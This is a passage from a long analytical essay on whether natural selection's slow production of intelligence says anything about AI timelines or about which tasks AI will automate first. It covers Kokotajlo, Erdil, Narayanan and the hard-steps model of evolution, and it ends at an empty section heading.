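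This fits Kokotajlo's view that progress follows a few measurable quantities, but it fits less well with the idea that size and training time are the only quantities that matter. Ideas contributed nearly as much as extra computation did, but they looked like a trend because they arrived quickly and steadily, in small pieces. The measure rates an idea by how much computation it saves, so it would not capture an ability that no amount of computation could produce, which is the kind of ability the achievability condition requires.

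### How much special sauce?

Kokotajlo uses "special sauce" to mean whatever transformative AI needs beyond size and training time, and he considers the amount required the biggest source of uncertainty about timelines. Evolution clearly put a great deal of it into people. But timelines depend on how much of it a machine needs, and the brain's history doesn't show how much that is.

His post uses two invented characters to set out the range of opinion on how much special sauce a machine needs. Shorty thinks it needs little, so once networks are big enough and train for long enough, engineers will work out the details within a few years. Longs thinks it needs enough to make the human-lifetime milestone a poor guide to dates, and that people will have to search for the missing parts as evolution did, have some brilliant new ideas, or copy the brain. A more extreme position than Longs's is that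 a machine needs about as much special sauce as the brain contains.

A comment that Kokotajlo quotes describes the same disagreement in technical terms. Some researchers, including many at OpenAI, seemed to think that a network with random starting weights and a short description could learn everything it needed in training. Others, especially those from neuroscience or cognitive science, thought engineers would have to build in many of the brain's innate assumptions about the world.

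The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has since suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of what makes the brain so capable might be its loss functions. A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Language models mostly use a very simple one, for predicting the next word or part of a word. He proposed that evolution gave the brain many loss functions, for different regions and stages of development. Together they would form a curriculum for each part of the brain, based on what had helped earlier animals learn.

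If he is right, the brain contains more special sauce than its wiring alone would suggest. That doesn't establish the necessity condition, because a machine might reach the same abilities with a crude loss function and far more data. But the missing piece is easier to imagine building if it is like "a lot of Python code", as Marblestone puts it, because engineers can write that once they know what it should do.

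Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, lists many abilities that AI still lacks, but he doesn't reason from evolution. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy called AI agents "cognitively lacking" and expected the problems to take about a decade to work through. He was also very hesitant to draw on the brain for inspiration, because developers aren't running the process that produced it. They train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, and he compares the results to ghosts or spirits, not animals. His decade is an estimate of how long known engineering problems will take, and it doesn't depend on how old the corresponding parts of the brain are.

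### When a list could carry some weight

A critic might reply that nobody has to be sure about any one feature. Several doubtful obstacles could still add up to a substantial chance of delay. To see how, take five features and suppose that each has a 0.3 chance of being necessary for transformative AI and, if it is necessary, a 0.2 chance of staying out of reach for a long time. These figures are purely illustrative, and neither Kokotajlo nor his critics proposed them. The chance that any one feature blocks progress is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

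1 − (1 − 0.06)⁵ ≈ 0.27

That is 27%, and with ten such features it would be 46%. Someone who had assumed a clear path to transformative AI should take such a list seriously.

This is compatible with a likelihood ratio near 1, because the 27% comes from the two probabilities and not from the existence of the list. If both probabilities are 0.1, the result for five features is 5%. To defend the higher figures, a critic has to argue for necessity and achievability one feature at a time, as Kokotajlo asked. A forecaster who had already allowed for unknown obstacles would also count them twice by adding the full 27%.

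The features may not be independent either. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, list abilities that they think current AI lacks: awareness of one's own thinking, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, reasoning to the best explanation, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. They trace them all to one missing training signal. Some brain functions shape behaviour in important ways but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model that learns only from what people write and do gets little information about them. They propose training on large neuroscience datasets, which don't yet exist.

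If they are right, the six gaps on the list are largely one gap. Suppose that the five features in the example all depend on a single signal, which has a 0.2 chance of staying out of reach. Each feature still has its own 0.3 chance of being necessary. The chance that at least one blocks progress is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 17%. If the features are also all necessary or all unnecessary together, the chance falls to 6%. Progress is then less likely to stall, but if it did, developers would lack several abilities at once.

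Investment may also make necessary features more likely to come within reach. In the 2025 interview, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would put far more effort into any feature that became a real bottleneck. If he is right, the figure of 0.2 should be lower for necessary features than for neglected ones. A critic could answer that the necessary features might also be the most fundamental and difficult. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either.

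### What Kokotajlo thinks now

Three years after the post, Kokotajlo noted that plenty of people were still making the arguments he had criticised. He also said that when someone mentioned the brain's efficiency or mystery in passing, he usually couldn't tell whether they were making the bad argument or had a better one in mind. That is a fair complaint about both speaker and listener, since a remark like "AI can't learn the way a child does" could be shorthand for a careful case that meets both conditions.

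Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and by 2025 was running the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, gives his median forecast for artificial general intelligence as 2029. Asked about longer timelines, he discussed the two features people most often mentioned, learning from little data and learning on the job, and gave much the same answer as in 2021. He thought engineers would probably solve both fairly soon, and that AI could automate most AI research without either ability. He pointed out that the first aeroplanes used energy less efficiently than birds, but people could burn more fuel, and AI companies can likewise spend billions of dollars training a model to do a job.

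He was far from certain, however. He put the chance that some gap of this kind was real, and that the current approach would peter out within a few years, at 30% or 40%. Even then, he thought the money and research going into AI would quite likely produce the missing breakthrough at some point in the following decade. He gave only a 10% to 20% chance to timelines much longer than ten years. He disagrees with the sceptics about how long it would take to find whatever today's methods lack, and wants them to argue why the gaps would last for decades, given how many large changes of method AI has seen in the past ten years.

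His confidence comes partly from the sceptics' poor record. Eminent researchers said deep learning couldn't manage causal reasoning or common sense, and a few years later it could. This is reasonable evidence against the next claim of the same kind, though probably weaker than it looks. The easier gaps close first, so the remaining ones are those that the most effort has failed to close, and past successes may overstate the chance of closing them.

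Alexander makes a related case in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough, then estimates the wait for a new approach with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, so an advance of that size might take another nine years. One as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, might take sixteen. The rule also implies a 25% chance that the smaller advance comes within three years, and the same chance that the larger one comes within about five. He expects little delay after the advance, because companies spent most of the five years between the 2017 design and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers.

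A rule of thumb applied to two dates is weak evidence, and it allows long waits as well as short ones. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is a ÷ (a + t), where a is the number of years so far. That gives Alexander's figures for the early arrivals, but also a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the smaller advance and more than 48 for the larger. Alexander thinks the true waits will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI can increasingly help them. A sceptic could point to evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, which would be far more directly relevant to the achievability condition than the age of the mammalian brain.

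## The case that natural selection's effort ranks tasks by difficulty

Kokotajlo's objection is about when machines will match people. Even if we can learn very little about that from evolution's slowness, it could still help us predict which human abilities machines will match first. In December 2024, Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, predicted that AI should struggle most where natural selection did most to improve the brain's methods.

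### Age and selection pressure

Erdil attributes differences in performance between learning systems to computation, data and algorithms (the procedures a system uses to learn and work things out). Since he thought the leading systems of 2024 had already caught up with the brain on the first two, he reasoned that algorithms as good as the brain's would have made them superhuman. They weren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. It can't have better ones for every task, because a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which nobody can do.

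Moravec's explanation implies that the brain's advantage lies in its oldest abilities. Erdil thinks this is only partly right. Basic communication is very old too, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. He therefore proposes two criteria, and expects an ability to be hard for AI if it meets both:

- It is old, so selection had many generations in which to improve it.
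- Doing it better greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce, so selection acted on it strongly during that time.

Vision and muscle control meet both criteria. Basic communication is old, but an animal that communicates unusually well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. Erdil therefore thinks selection on this ability was weak until human culture began to grow rapidly. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have improved it much, however useful it has been.

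The communication example is weaker than it looks. Computers exchange data quickly because they have cables, while people use mouths and ears, so the difference in speed is poor evidence about how good either one's algorithms are. Many animals also depend on calls to find mates or avoid predators, so selection on communication may have been strong. Nobody can directly measure how strongly selection acted on an ability over hundreds of millions of years, which makes it easy to decide that selection must have been weak because machines turned out to be good at the task.

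Both criteria assume that extra time kept bringing improvements. If evolution reached the best possible design early, the remaining generations added nothing. Erdil admits this, but takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as some evidence, though not decisive, that long refinement helped.

He also gives data a large role, expecting AI to take over a task sooner if it can learn from far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Language evolved recently and vast amounts of text are available, so he isn't surprised that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

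### Differences between people as a clue

Erdil suggests estimating past selection from how much people differ today. Where selection has strongly favoured a trait for a long time, almost everyone should have a version close to the best. He writes that nobody expects one person's genes to make their metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but that genes could easily make one person ten times as productive as another at mathematical research. He thinks this also explains why Moravec's paradox surprises people. In his view, controlling our muscles is harder than talking, and talking is harder than chess, but we assume the reverse because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else.

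His rule is that the more the best people outperform the median person at a task after equal training, the sooner AI should do it. Equal training is essential because a concert pianist, for example, plays far better than the median person mainly because the median person has hardly practised, so we can't learn anything about evolution from that gap.

Erdil calls the rule one signal among many, and it has some obvious problems. A mathematician slightly quicker than her rivals may publish many more theorems, because only the first proof gets the credit, so a tenfold difference in output needn't come from a tenfold difference in ability. Skills also have no common unit, so it isn't clear how many chess rating points equal a one-second improvement in the 100 metres.

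*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's theory to the whole American labour market. Three language models rated about 19,000 job tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the tasks depend on know-how that is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's algorithms surpass AI's. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored as the most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least.

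This agrees closely with Erdil's own forecasts but doesn't test them, because the scores are language models' opinions of the tasks, not measurements of AI doing them. Schaal also concedes that the instructions may have influenced the ratings, since they gave debugging software as an example of a task with plentiful data. One result suggests that data may matter more than evolutionary history. Schaal compared the ratings with an earlier index of how much language models could speed up each job. With several other indices held constant, a one-point rise on that index went with a 0.74-point rise in the rating for data, but only a 0.18-point rise in the rating for variation between people.

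### The same premise, the opposite order

Brooks also believed that the old abilities were the hard ones. He concluded that engineers should build them first, after which the recent ones would be simple. Erdil draws the opposite lesson, that AI will master many recent abilities first because they are simple. He listed four kinds of work that AI should partly or fully automate early:

- **The abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research.** The only obstacle he saw was a shortage of good training data, which he expected developers to overcome by paying people to produce it and by generating it with machines.
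- **Software engineering.** Programming is new, and programmers have published an enormous amount of code.
- **Art that needs neither physical skill nor a human artist.** His examples were novels, music and digital images.
- **Much of high-level management, especially the parts that people can do remotely.** He expected social and legal pressures to keep humans in these posts, so AI would make managers much more productive without replacing them.

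He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later, because it takes dexterity. He doesn't think working in person is enough to protect a job from automation. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but he thinks their jobs make few demands on perception or movement.

Brooks and Erdil disagree about whether a machine can have recently evolved abilities, such as reasoning, without older ones, such as moving and sensing. If reasoning depends on the older abilities, their difficulty delays everything, and the history of the brain supports long timelines. That history instead favours short timelines if reasoning doesn't need this foundation or can borrow it from human writing. AI research is on Erdil's early list, and AI that could do it might then help engineers with everything on the late list, including robots. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI could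 be transformative even if plumbing still required humans.

Even so, the ranking doesn't show when AI will master any task. It would be equally correct if AI mastered mathematics in 2026 and plumbing in 2035, or mathematics in 2126 and plumbing in 2300. Erdil assumes that computation keeps growing, but how fast it grows is a separate question. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he estimated a roughly 10% to 20% chance, perhaps more, of human-level AI by 2030, based on how much computation it might take to find algorithms as good as the brain's. He used the ranking only to predict which tasks AI would master first. On that question he disagreed with an influential study of language models and jobs, which had treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation. Erdil thought it was a sign of the opposite.

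### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

Mathematics has gone much as Erdil expected. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, an AI made by Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks, which also cover a more general version of the hypothesis. His guide for human readers was still unfinished at 265 pages on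 22 November.

AI has changed other sciences less completely than mathematics. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to check what AI produces. Erdil's forecast covered only the abstract parts of research, and we would expect such a backlog if those parts had sped up and the rest had not.

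AI now writes most of the new code at some leading companies. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, although engineers still had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person and hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Human attention now limits the agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

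Progress in automating AI research is harder to judge. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the head of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This fits Erdil's forecast, but an interview remark by the laboratory's own head is weak evidence.

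Euronews (2026) reported Anthropic's estimates that AI could in theory handle 91.3% of management work and 83.7% of work in arts and media, but the same article shows actual use lagging well behind. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests automation more directly, with 108 long computer tasks from professional work, many of them in research, education and creative production. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In June the best system fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and scored 54.8% when partial work counted. Stronger models have come out since, so the score is probably out of date, but it shows that AI still failed at much routine office work only five months before the Riemann proof.

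Hiring managers at Anthropic have started to put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. This fits Erdil's expectation that AI would assist managers before replacing them, but Anthropic is a single, unusual company.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots could do little general repair work, one of the jobs he expected to last, even in highly controlled surroundings. It also rated driving as highly exposed to automation, which fits poorly with the theory that perception will be automated late.

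So Erdil was right about mathematics and largely right about software, but it is still unclear whether he was right about art and management. His successes are less impressive than they would have been ten years earlier, because language models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming by December 2024. Someone who knew nothing about evolution could have made the same forecasts by extending that trend. Art and management would be better tests, but they have the least evidence so far.

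### Narayanan's objections

In January 2026, Arvind Narayanan argued against this whole line of thought in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He mainly criticized the popular saying that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. He pointed out that nobody had tested it. A test would require choosing a sample of tasks, which is the difficult part, then measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI and plotting the results.

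Narayanan argued that AI researchers notice only half of the possible tasks. They ignore those that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, because there is nothing left to discover. They also tend to avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, because nobody makes any progress. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Among those, human and machine difficulty will be opposites, whether or not this holds for tasks in general.

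He was right about the popular saying, and results from 2026 support him. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares people with three leading models on mazes, Sudoku, Minesweeper and two other kinds of puzzle. Puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too, with an average correlation between 0.59 and 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and if the saying were true, the correlation would be negative. AI also fails more often at longer tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, two leading models completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

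These results do less damage to Erdil, who expects difficulty for people and difficulty for AI to agree except where natural selection has given people a special advantage. All Sudoku puzzles are equally new in evolutionary terms, so his theory predicts that the ones people find hard will usually be hard for AI too. *CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people think and feel, shows both the agreement and the exceptions. On most kinds of question, models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. But in one cluster, the experts always agreed and the models averaged below 30%. Judging what others know and want may well be an old and strongly selected ability, but that is a guess made after seeing the result.

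A fair test of Erdil's version would need a broad sample of tasks, an independent estimate of how strongly selection acted on each, and measurements of how well AI does them. Schaal's index has a broad sample and attempts to estimate selection independently, but it lacks measurements of AI performance, so this part of Narayanan's criticism still stands.

His other main objection is that the early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about open-ended matters takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without everything animal brains learned first. This is close to Brooks's view, and if it is right, the early half of Erdil's list should be much harder than Erdil thinks.

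The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the broadest form of this objection. Nobody had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the new ideas in the proof. Whatever the old animal abilities contribute to mathematics, Claude either didn't need them or got enough of them from text.

But Narayanan also offered a non-biological explanation, that AI may get good at a task when it can easily check its own attempts. The proof fits this explanation as well as it fits Erdil's. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which are sound. Mathematicians can check proofs perfectly with Lean, and programmers can at least test their code by running it, so both theories predict AI's success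 in these fields. The complaints from scientists and Anthropic's staff also suggest that checking matters, since both groups now have more AI output than they can verify.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for law, business strategy and much of science. Erdil should expect AI to master these skills fairly early, once it has enough data, because they are as recent as mathematics. Narayanan should expect AI to master them late, because feedback on them is slow, expensive or disputed. Narayanan wrote in January that AI was still far from replacing human experts in such fields, and the 2026 results on mathematics and code don't show that this has changed.

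Narayanan was just as critical of people who find the later half of the list reassuring. Vision used to be a standard example of an ability too old and refined for machines, until deep learning produced a breakthrough in about 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s and were waiting mainly for faster chips. He thinks robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, so even if plumbing is automated after mathematics, the gap might be short.

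## Does a long wait in evolution mean a feature was hard to find?

Premise 4, that evolution took a long time to produce X, supports a forecast only if a long wait suggests a difficult search. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* (2022), a review of research on how rare intelligent life is, illustrates the idea with crows working on a puzzle. If they take a long time, the puzzle is probably difficult. But the experimenters would know when the crows received the puzzle, how much they wanted the reward, and how many never solved it. Biologists know much less about how the brain evolved.

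### Delays that don't come from searching

For most of Earth's history, the air had too little oxygen for humans to survive. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the air held only traces of oxygen for up to 52% of the planet's history. Oxygen didn't settle near today's level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through that history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. So no run of lucky mutations could have produced a technological species much earlier. Humans appeared about 400 million years after the air became breathable, which is less than a tenth of the Earth's age.

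Oxygen may not explain every delay. The first animals probably needed only 0.1% to 1% of today's oxygen level, and by some estimates the air had passed that level hundreds of millions of years before the oldest animal fossils.

Competitors can also cause a delay. The first lineage to evolve an ability may use up the opportunities that ability creates. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) notes that mammal and bird brains have grown fairly steadily relative to bodies since a mass extinction removed the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago. If dinosaurs had been holding mammals back, the delay lasted well over 100 million years and ended by accident.

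Weak selection has a similar effect. Large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, so greater intelligence often didn't help animals leave more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom add that when selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, and any later improvement that depends on it has to wait. A species can also get stuck with a design that a large change would improve but every small change would make worse, whereas a human designer could notice this and start again.

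Finally, a process can take a long time because it has many steps, even if none of them is difficult. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson mentions the possibility that complex life needed a large number of innovations, each of which took time but led predictably to the next.

### How quickly an eye can evolve

Selection may have needed much less time to produce some features than the long waits before they appeared. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long selection would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye with a focusing lens. The patch had a protective layer on top, receptor cells in the middle and pigment cells underneath. In each generation, some property such as a length, a width or a protein density changed by 0.005%, and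 the model kept changes that improved the image.

The transformation took about 364,000 generations. Tiny changes add up to a great deal over that many generations, because each one multiplies the effect of those before it:

1.00005³⁶⁴'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 80 million

For a small animal that breeds once a year, 364,000 generations take 364,000 years, well under a thousandth of the time since the first nervous systems. An animal with a generation of 25 years would need about nine million years to evolve the same changes. The search would be equally hard for both animals, but measuring it in years would make it look 25 times as hard for the second.

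The calculation has "pessimistic" in its title but depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that selection favours sharper vision in every generation, that a suitable small improvement is always available, and that the light-sensitive patch already exists. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical model, although people sometimes describe it as a simulation. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, which describes a web version, reports preliminary support for the result but notes that the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry.

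The estimate also leaves out the brain, which by Moravec's estimate does nearly all the work of seeing, so it can't show that vision was easy to evolve. It does show that a feature can first appear after hundreds of millions of years even if the search for it took less than one million.

### Why every observer has a successful history

Another advantage of the crow experiment over the history of life is that the experimenter sees the failures. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where it evolved. This observation selection effect also applies to timing. A planet is habitable for a limited period, so its inhabitants must find that every step they needed happened within that period, even if the usual wait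 for one of those steps is a trillion years.

*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the origin of life, calling the observed timing in such cases "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

Hanson's lock example shows how the effect changes durations. Someone has one hour to open five locks in sequence by guessing at random. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds within the hour, and Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in those rare successes.

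| | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Lock 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Lock 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lock 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Lock 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, and the fifth lock takes as long as the fourth even though it is ten times as hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a lock that takes a million years to open on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those attempts.

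### The mathematics of hard steps

Suppose that a hard step, which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, has a constant small chance f of happening in each unit of time once everything it depends on is in place. The probability density for a wait of length t is then:

f × e^(−ft)

If the expected wait, 1/f, is much longer than the available window T, then ft stays close to zero throughout the window and the exponential stays close to 1. The density is therefore about f at every moment in the window, so the step is about as likely to happen early as late.

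For n hard steps in a row, the joint density is about f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ. The durations have dropped out of the formula, so every way of dividing the window among the steps is equally likely. The difficulty of the steps determines how many planets succeed, but it has almost no effect on what the successful histories look like. The n waits and the time left over at the end all follow the same distribution, and together they fill the window, so each has the same average:

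average gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

This roughly reproduces Hanson's figures. The easy locks take about 0.085 hours, and splitting the rest of the hour equally between the three other locks and the time left over gives 0.23 hours each. Lock 3's figure is slightly lower because its usual time is no longer than the window, so it isn't fully hard.

These are averages, and the gaps in a single history can be quite uneven. In Hanson's model, the standard deviation of each gap is at least 76% of its average. Hanson notes in *New Hard Steps Results* that the result holds even if the chance of success is nearly constant only near the start of the wait.

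The same reasoning limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of finishing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ, so among planets that finish within the window T, the fraction that finish by t is (t/T)ⁿ. Shulman and Bostrom put the Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so intelligence appeared after 80% of the window. With seven hard steps:

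(4.4 ÷ 5.5)⁷ = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

Only 21% of planets where intelligence evolved would have finished as early as the Earth did. That share would be 41% with four steps, about 1% with twenty, and about one in five billion with a hundred. With four steps, the average time left over would be 5.5 ÷ 5, or 1.1 billion years.

The Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few extremely lucky steps, but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that between the hard steps, evolution must have moved at its ordinary pace, without help from the selection effect. Waiting for oxygen lowers the limit on the number of hard steps, since a fixed delay leaves less time for them.

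### Were there any hard steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter gave a reason in 1983 to think that hard steps exist. Intelligent life took as long to appear, to within a factor of about two, as the sun will go on supporting life. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve depends on biology, while the sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be close. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter argued that it typically takes much longer than the sun lasts. Observers would then exist only on the lucky planets where it evolved in time, and most of them would appear late.

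*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) checks how often unrelated timescales coincide outside biology. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38, or 1.3%, are within a factor of ten of one year. That supports Carter's claim that a coincidence would be surprising, provided the two times are unrelated. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), however, treats our position near the end of the habitable period as only weak evidence that life rarely develops into intelligence.

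How much we should conclude from this depends on what people can infer from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules for this inference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room.

Under the **Self-Sampling Assumption**, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some suitable group. Someone in a room should consider heads and tails equally likely before looking at the room number. If the number is ten or below, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone has a number that low after heads but only 1% do after tails.

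Under the **Self-Indication Assumption**, existing at all is also evidence for whichever hypothesis has more observers. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and a low number brings the odds back to even.

Under self-sampling alone, we can't learn how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that we exist. We have to look at other evidence, such as the timing of the steps and whether any of them happened more than once. If we add self-indication, someone who began equally confident in the two possibilities above would end up considering common intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as rare intelligence, because it would produce that many times more people like us. But if intelligence were very easy to evolve, it would usually appear early, and few observers would look back on 4.5 billion years of history. Self-indication therefore favours the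 possibility that intelligence evolves fairly reliably but typically takes billions of years.

Many people will find this conclusion too strong for so little evidence. The same rule implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an objection from Whitmire that has a similar effect. Before life began, the Earth was indistinguishable from other lifeless planets of its type, so Whitmire treats it as a representative sample and its later success as informative. But we didn't choose the Earth at random from those planets. We study its history because we live here, and nobody lives on the planets where life never began.

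If the self-indication assumption is correct, the Earth's waiting times are probably more typical, which makes them somewhat better evidence of how hard features were to find. They would still include the time spent waiting for oxygen. If the assumption is wrong, the typical wait for a step that happened only once, and that we needed, could be almost any amount longer than the wait we observe.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

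The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that any other animals did. Convergent evolution is therefore much better evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve than the date it appeared.

The worm-like ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. The crow and human lineages separated about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago. They also use tools, have some sense of number, and can pass a mirror test of self-recognition.

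Complex learning and tool use have therefore evolved several times from simple nervous systems. This is evidence that no step between the first simple nervous systems and the brain of a crow was extraordinarily improbable. Brooks and Moravec thought much of the hard part of intelligence evolved during roughly this period.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution:

- An octopus or a crow may think in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player without being much use for anything else.
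- The common ancestor may have been lucky in ways that all its descendants inherited. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Nerve cells themselves could conceal a similar piece of luck.
- No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so there could still be a very hard step between crows and people. However, humans now occupy that niche and have outlived their closest relatives, so the lack of a second example is weaker evidence than it seems.

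If one extinction allowed larger brains to evolve in both birds and mammals, as Hanson's observation about dinosaurs suggests, then crows and elephants aren't fully independent of each other or of humans. The octopus is the strongest of the three cases, because its line separated from ours so early and it lives in the sea.

Convergence rules out extreme luck, but evolution may still have needed a long and difficult search through an enormous number of animals to produce these abilities, even if no step was improbable.

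### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years or so since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one produced humans. The other six would fall at random times in the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last six million years is about:

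6 × 6 million ÷ 4,400 million ≈ 0.8%

Hanson makes the same claim for the last hundred million years. On the same assumptions, the chance of a second hard step in that period is about 13%, so his version is much less secure.

If the model is right, the changes that turned an ape's brain into a human one did not include a series of extremely improbable inventions, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build human-level AI. But they could have included one, and the model puts no limit on how improbable it was. Carter's two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) similarly pairs the genetic code with symbolic language.

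This is another reason to doubt Brooks's claim that the latest abilities must be simple because they appeared quickly. The wait for a hard step begins when its prerequisites are in place, which for language could have been long before the split from chimpanzees. Even an extremely improbable step can then happen at any time, and it will look sudden when it does.

In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) extended the simple model to include catastrophes that can undo an earlier step. If these catastrophes affect complex life more than simple life, then in histories where all the hard steps are completed, the steps cluster closer to the present. Several could then fall within the past 500 million years, where the simple model predicts few.

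Some kinds of bad luck wouldn't affect the timing. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over and can rarely evolve into an intelligent one. Our ancestors would have needed great luck to start with a good design, but there would be no long gap in the record. Shulman and Bostrom think similar dead ends could conceivably trap engineers too, although people are better at abandoning a design and trying another.

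### The dispute since 2021

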